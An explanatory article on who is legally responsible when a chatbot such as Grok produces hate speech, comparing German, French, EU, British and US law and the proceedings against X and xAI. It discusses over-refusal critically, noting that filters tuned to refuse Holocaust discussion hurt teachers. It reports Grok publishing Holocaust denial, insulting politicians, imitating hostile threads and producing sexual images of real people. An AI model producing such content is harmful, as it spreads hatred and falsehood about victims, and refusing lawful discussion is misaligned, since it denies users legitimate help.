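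The case against the user is strongest when they asked for hateful text and then spread it. Someone who posts a chatbot's propaganda is responsible for that post, but a user who asked an innocent question and got a hateful reply has done nothing wrong. In July 2026, xAI sued a 67-year-old man, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). A win for xAI would do little to clarify who is responsible for hateful replies that no user requested.

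The developer has the most control over the output, but criminal law usually requires intent. A company that trained its model to reject Holocaust denial did not intend a particular denial that the model produced. Civil courts can be less demanding. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok posted a false claim about Campact, a German campaign group. The court held the company responsible for what its bot published.

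Platforms are often protected from liability for illegal posts they don't know about, because someone else wrote them. X would have trouble relying on this protection for Grok's posts, because xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to the same corporate group.

### German and French criminal law

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups. It also allows up to five years in prison for publicly denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. It makes exceptions for teaching, research, art and reporting, so a chatbot may quote a denier to explain why he is wrong. German criminal law applies only to individuals, though authorities can fine a company for offences by its managers.

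France's press law of 1881 punishes incitement to hatred, and a 1990 amendment, the Gayssot Act, made it a crime to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity. Either offence carries a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

Another French law, from 1982, sets the order in which people are held responsible for such offences online. Prosecutors look first to the director of the publication, if the message was fixed before publication. Otherwise they look to the author, and failing that to the "producer", a term French courts have applied to people who set up online forums. This order suits a news site with an editor, but a chatbot's reply has no human author and usually no editor. Responsibility could therefore fall on whoever runs the service, though this reading is untested.

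### EU duties for platforms and developers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, rather than defining hate speech itself. Holocaust denial is therefore illegal content in Germany and France. A platform that hosts a user's post is not liable for it until it knows the post is illegal, and must then act promptly.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA oblige X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. X must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These duties apply to the company's precautions, so a regulator doesn't have to prove who "wrote" a particular reply. The maximum fine is 6%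 of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU's AI Act contains no general ban on hateful output, and its new ban on "nudification" tools concerns sexual images. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and it requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for those makers lists four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hate speech is not on the list, although the Act's preamble mentions discriminatory content as a possible risk. The Digital Services Act is therefore more useful than the AI Act for dealing with hateful replies on a large social network.

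### Britain's gap for private chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to protect users from illegal content, including content that stirs up racial or religious hatred. Holocaust denial is not itself a crime in Britain, but it can become one if the speaker also stirs up hatred or sends a grossly offensive message. In 2018, a court convicted a woman over songs that mocked the Holocaust.

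Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from the British communications regulator, explains that the Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. Lawmakers wrote these categories before chatbots were common, so they fit chatbots awkwardly. The table applies Ofcom's explanation to one chatbot answer containing illegal hate speech.

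| Where the answer appears | Do the illegal-content duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A user copies it into a social media post | Yes, as with a post the user wrote |
| A chatbot posts it in a public thread | Yes, if it counts as user-generated |
| A chatbot gives it privately, using web search results | Yes, if it counts as search content |
| A chatbot gives it privately, from the model alone | No |

The answers in the last two rows could be identical. A company could avoid these duties by switching off web search, which would not make the answer less hateful.

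Grok's public replies are a borderline case on a strict reading of the Act. A bot can count as a user only if the platform's provider doesn't control it, and X's own group runs Grok. But the Act also covers text that a user generates with an automated tool, which fairly describes tagging Grok in a thread. To judge whether the text is illegal, the platform must consider the intentions of the person who controls the tool. That could be the user or xAI, and their intentions may have been very different. Elliott quotes a British government statement on the vulgar roasts of March 2026 that took the broader view.

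*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) acknowledged the gap for private chatbots and proposed letting ministers close it by regulation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now contains that power, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. The power covers illegal text as well as images, but has no effect until ministers write the regulations. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week consultation, which ministers began on December 8, 2026.

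### The United States

The First Amendment has no exception for hate speech. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Threats and defamation are also punishable, but Holocaust denial is legal.

A chatbot's words may not count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do. Even if a developer has no free-speech right in the output, users may have a right to receive it.

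Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A chatbot developer could argue that its model merely rearranges what users and websites supply. The argument that the developer is at least partly responsible seems stronger, because its program composes the sentences and the law's two main authors have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI. Courts have not settled the question. The answer matters a great deal when a chatbot falsely accuses a named person of a crime, but little when it denies the Holocaust, because Holocaust denial is not an offence in the United States.

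The federal government also sets conditions as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual and historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions for including these principles in contracts. A model that denied the Holocaust would violate the first principle. The second is harder to apply to hate speech, because one official may see a refusal to write anti-immigrant jokes as ordinary safety and another may see it as ideology. The order lets vendors show their neutrality by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications, so they have a good reason to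 write their hate-speech policies in terms that apply equally to every group.

### One reply in Berlin, London and Chicago

Imagine that an X user planning a trip to Auschwitz asks Grok what to see there, and Grok answers publicly that nobody was gassed at the camp. People in three cities read the reply and report it.

| | Berlin | London | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text illegal? | Yes, if it could disturb the public peace | Not for the denial alone | No |
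| What must X do? | Act promptly once it knows the text is illegal | Assess the report, and remove the text if it breaks another law | Nothing, unless its own rules forbid the text |
| Who could be in trouble? | X or xAI, and any person who knowingly spreads the denial | X, if it has poor systems for dealing with illegal content | Nobody, for the denial itself |

The person who asked is safe in all three cities. X could satisfy German law by hiding the reply only in Germany. Deleting it everywhere would be simpler, and American law doesn't prevent a private company from doing that.

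Small changes to the reply would change the legal outcome. If it also abused Jews in words likely to stir up racial hatred, it could be illegal in London. If it accused a living Chicago historian of forging the evidence, the historian could sue for defamation, and xAI might try to invoke Section 230. If Grok gave the original reply in a private chat without searching the web, British regulators would have no power over it, and German prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had denied the Holocaust publicly.

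### The proceedings against Grok and X

Several cases that people describe as being about "Grok" are mainly about sexual images.

| Proceeding | Hateful or insulting text | Sexual images | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris criminal inquiry | Holocaust denial | Yes | With investigating judges since May 2026 |
| Turkish restrictions and inquiry | Insults to politicians and others | No | Court blocked some posts in July 2025 |
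| Polish complaint to the European Commission | Insults to politicians | No | Commission received it in July 2025 |
| Commission's Grok investigation | Not named, but illegal content in general is covered | Yes | Open since January 2026 |
| Ofcom's Grok investigation | Not the reason for the case | Yes | Open since January 2026 |
| Ofcom's work on hate and terror content | Illegal posts that users report | No | X is reporting quarterly |

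The French case is the most important one for hate speech. Prosecutors opened it in July 2025 to examine X's algorithm. That November, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The anti-racism groups LDH and SOS Racisme announced a criminal complaint and reports to the police and the French media regulator in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025). The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that Grok was soon giving accurate answers about Auschwitz again. Prosecutors still added the earlier reply to their inquiry and said they would analyse how the AI functions, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

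The inquiry expanded again in January 2026, this time to sexual deepfakes, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. In February, the Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor's office, listed Holocaust denial as a separate offence under investigation. Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. On May 6, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In its statement, the Parquet de Paris (2026) described the offence as denial "facilitated" by Grok, which treats the chatbot as a tool and leaves open which person or company used it to commit the offence.

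Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that the judges can summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation or, if they don't appear, issue a warrant with the same effect. Being under formal investigation is not a conviction. In late August, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). Musk called the inquiry "politically motivated" in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz reply.

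After Grok insulted Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others in July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of the posts, and prosecutors opened an inquiry. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of reports on the affair, mentions no outcome. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, but it would not count as hate speech under most chatbot policies.

Poland complained to the European Commission that month, after Grok abused Polish politicians. A Commission spokesman replied that Grok posed possible risks involving illegal content and fundamental rights, which the DSA required X to assess and reduce.

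The European Commission opened a formal investigation only in January 2026, after users made Grok produce sexual images of real people. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), gives sexual images as the only example of illegal content. The investigation could also cover Holocaust denial, since it concerns illegal content generally, but the announcement doesn't commit the Commission to that. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission is examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. That system affects which hateful posts people see, not what the chatbot writes.

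In a separate matter, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, the first fine under the law, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct breaches of the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

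Ofcom keeps its two lines of work on X separate. Its Grok investigation began with sexual images, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom had reached no finding by then and planned another update before the end of the year. The possible fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom (2026) had explained that the gap in the Act prevented it from investigating xAI's standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

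The other line of work concerns users' posts. In May, after attacks on Jews in Manchester and London, Ofcom (2026) accepted a commitment from X to review reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. These targets still allow some reviews to take much longer. If X reviewed 85% of reports in six hours, the other 15% could take more than five days on average without breaking either target. Neither target measures whether X's decisions are correct.

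X sent its first quarterly results to Ofcom (2026) in October. It had met the targets, but the regulator was still concerned about illegal hate on the platform, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The commitment could help someone who reports a hateful post by Grok, but it does not prevent Grok from writing more of them.

### Did X have to assess Grok?

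Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the DSA and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, even though the bot answers people all over the site. The first DSA assessments were due in August 2023 and Grok launched that November, which partly excuses the omission from the earliest report but not from the later two.

Whether the omission broke the law depends on what counts as X's service. Article 34 covers a platform's service and "its related systems, including algorithmic systems". X could argue that xAI, a different company, provides Grok, and that Grok's separate app and website are not part of a social network. Vergnolle identified three variants of Grok and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

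Her conclusion is convincing for the bot that replies on X. Users prompt it from a post, and X shows its answers to everyone. X has been building Grok into its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The AI Act's preamble also says that a model embedded in a very large platform falls under the DSA's rules on risk. Her argument is weaker for someone who uses Grok's own app and never opens X.

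The Commission is also asking whether X should have sent it a special report before adding Grok's features. Such a report might have mattered more than the annual ones. An honest assessment of a bot that replies in hostile threads would have had to consider whether it would imitate them, as Grok did in July 2025. Before Grok's Auschwitz reply that November, the Commission's spokesman had said publicly that X had to assess these risks.

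A poor risk assessment can itself be a breach. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission accused Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), of failing to analyse the risk of scam advertisements properly and not learning from earlier experience. Meta can still contest this. If the Commission confirms the finding, a company whose reports left out a whole chatbot would find it hard to argue that they were good enough.

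A useful assessment of hate speech would include test results for hostile threads and each major language, the filter's misses and false alarms, and a record of every change to the bot's instructions. A developer that tests its chatbot properly will have most of this already.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws say that governments should not decide which opinions a machine may express. Their best example is Turkey's response, which used legal powers to shield a president from insults. They also argue that the laws encourage platforms to block too much, because a platform can face a large fine for leaving illegal text online, while users will rarely sue over an unanswered lawful question. The easiest solution is to lower the filter's threshold until the chatbot refuses to discuss the Holocaust at all, which would hurt teachers far more than Holocaust deniers.

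Supporters can reply that German and French law punish a narrow set of statements and allow history lessons. The DSA requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they assess risks, and lets users challenge removals. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek to block sites routinely, because of the effect on free expression. A guardrail also doesn't stop people in Chicago from writing the post themselves.

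The reply works well for a false claim that a company's own bot publishes to strangers. It is less convincing for private chats, where a user may be exploring an idea they would never repeat, and for vague duties to reduce "risk", which a nervous company can meet by refusing too much. Regulators could ease the pressure to over-refuse by asking how often a chatbot wrongly refuses or blocks lawful requests, as well as how often it produces illegal text. The DSA already requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation of users' posts, so asking for the same figures about a chatbot's replies would be a small step.
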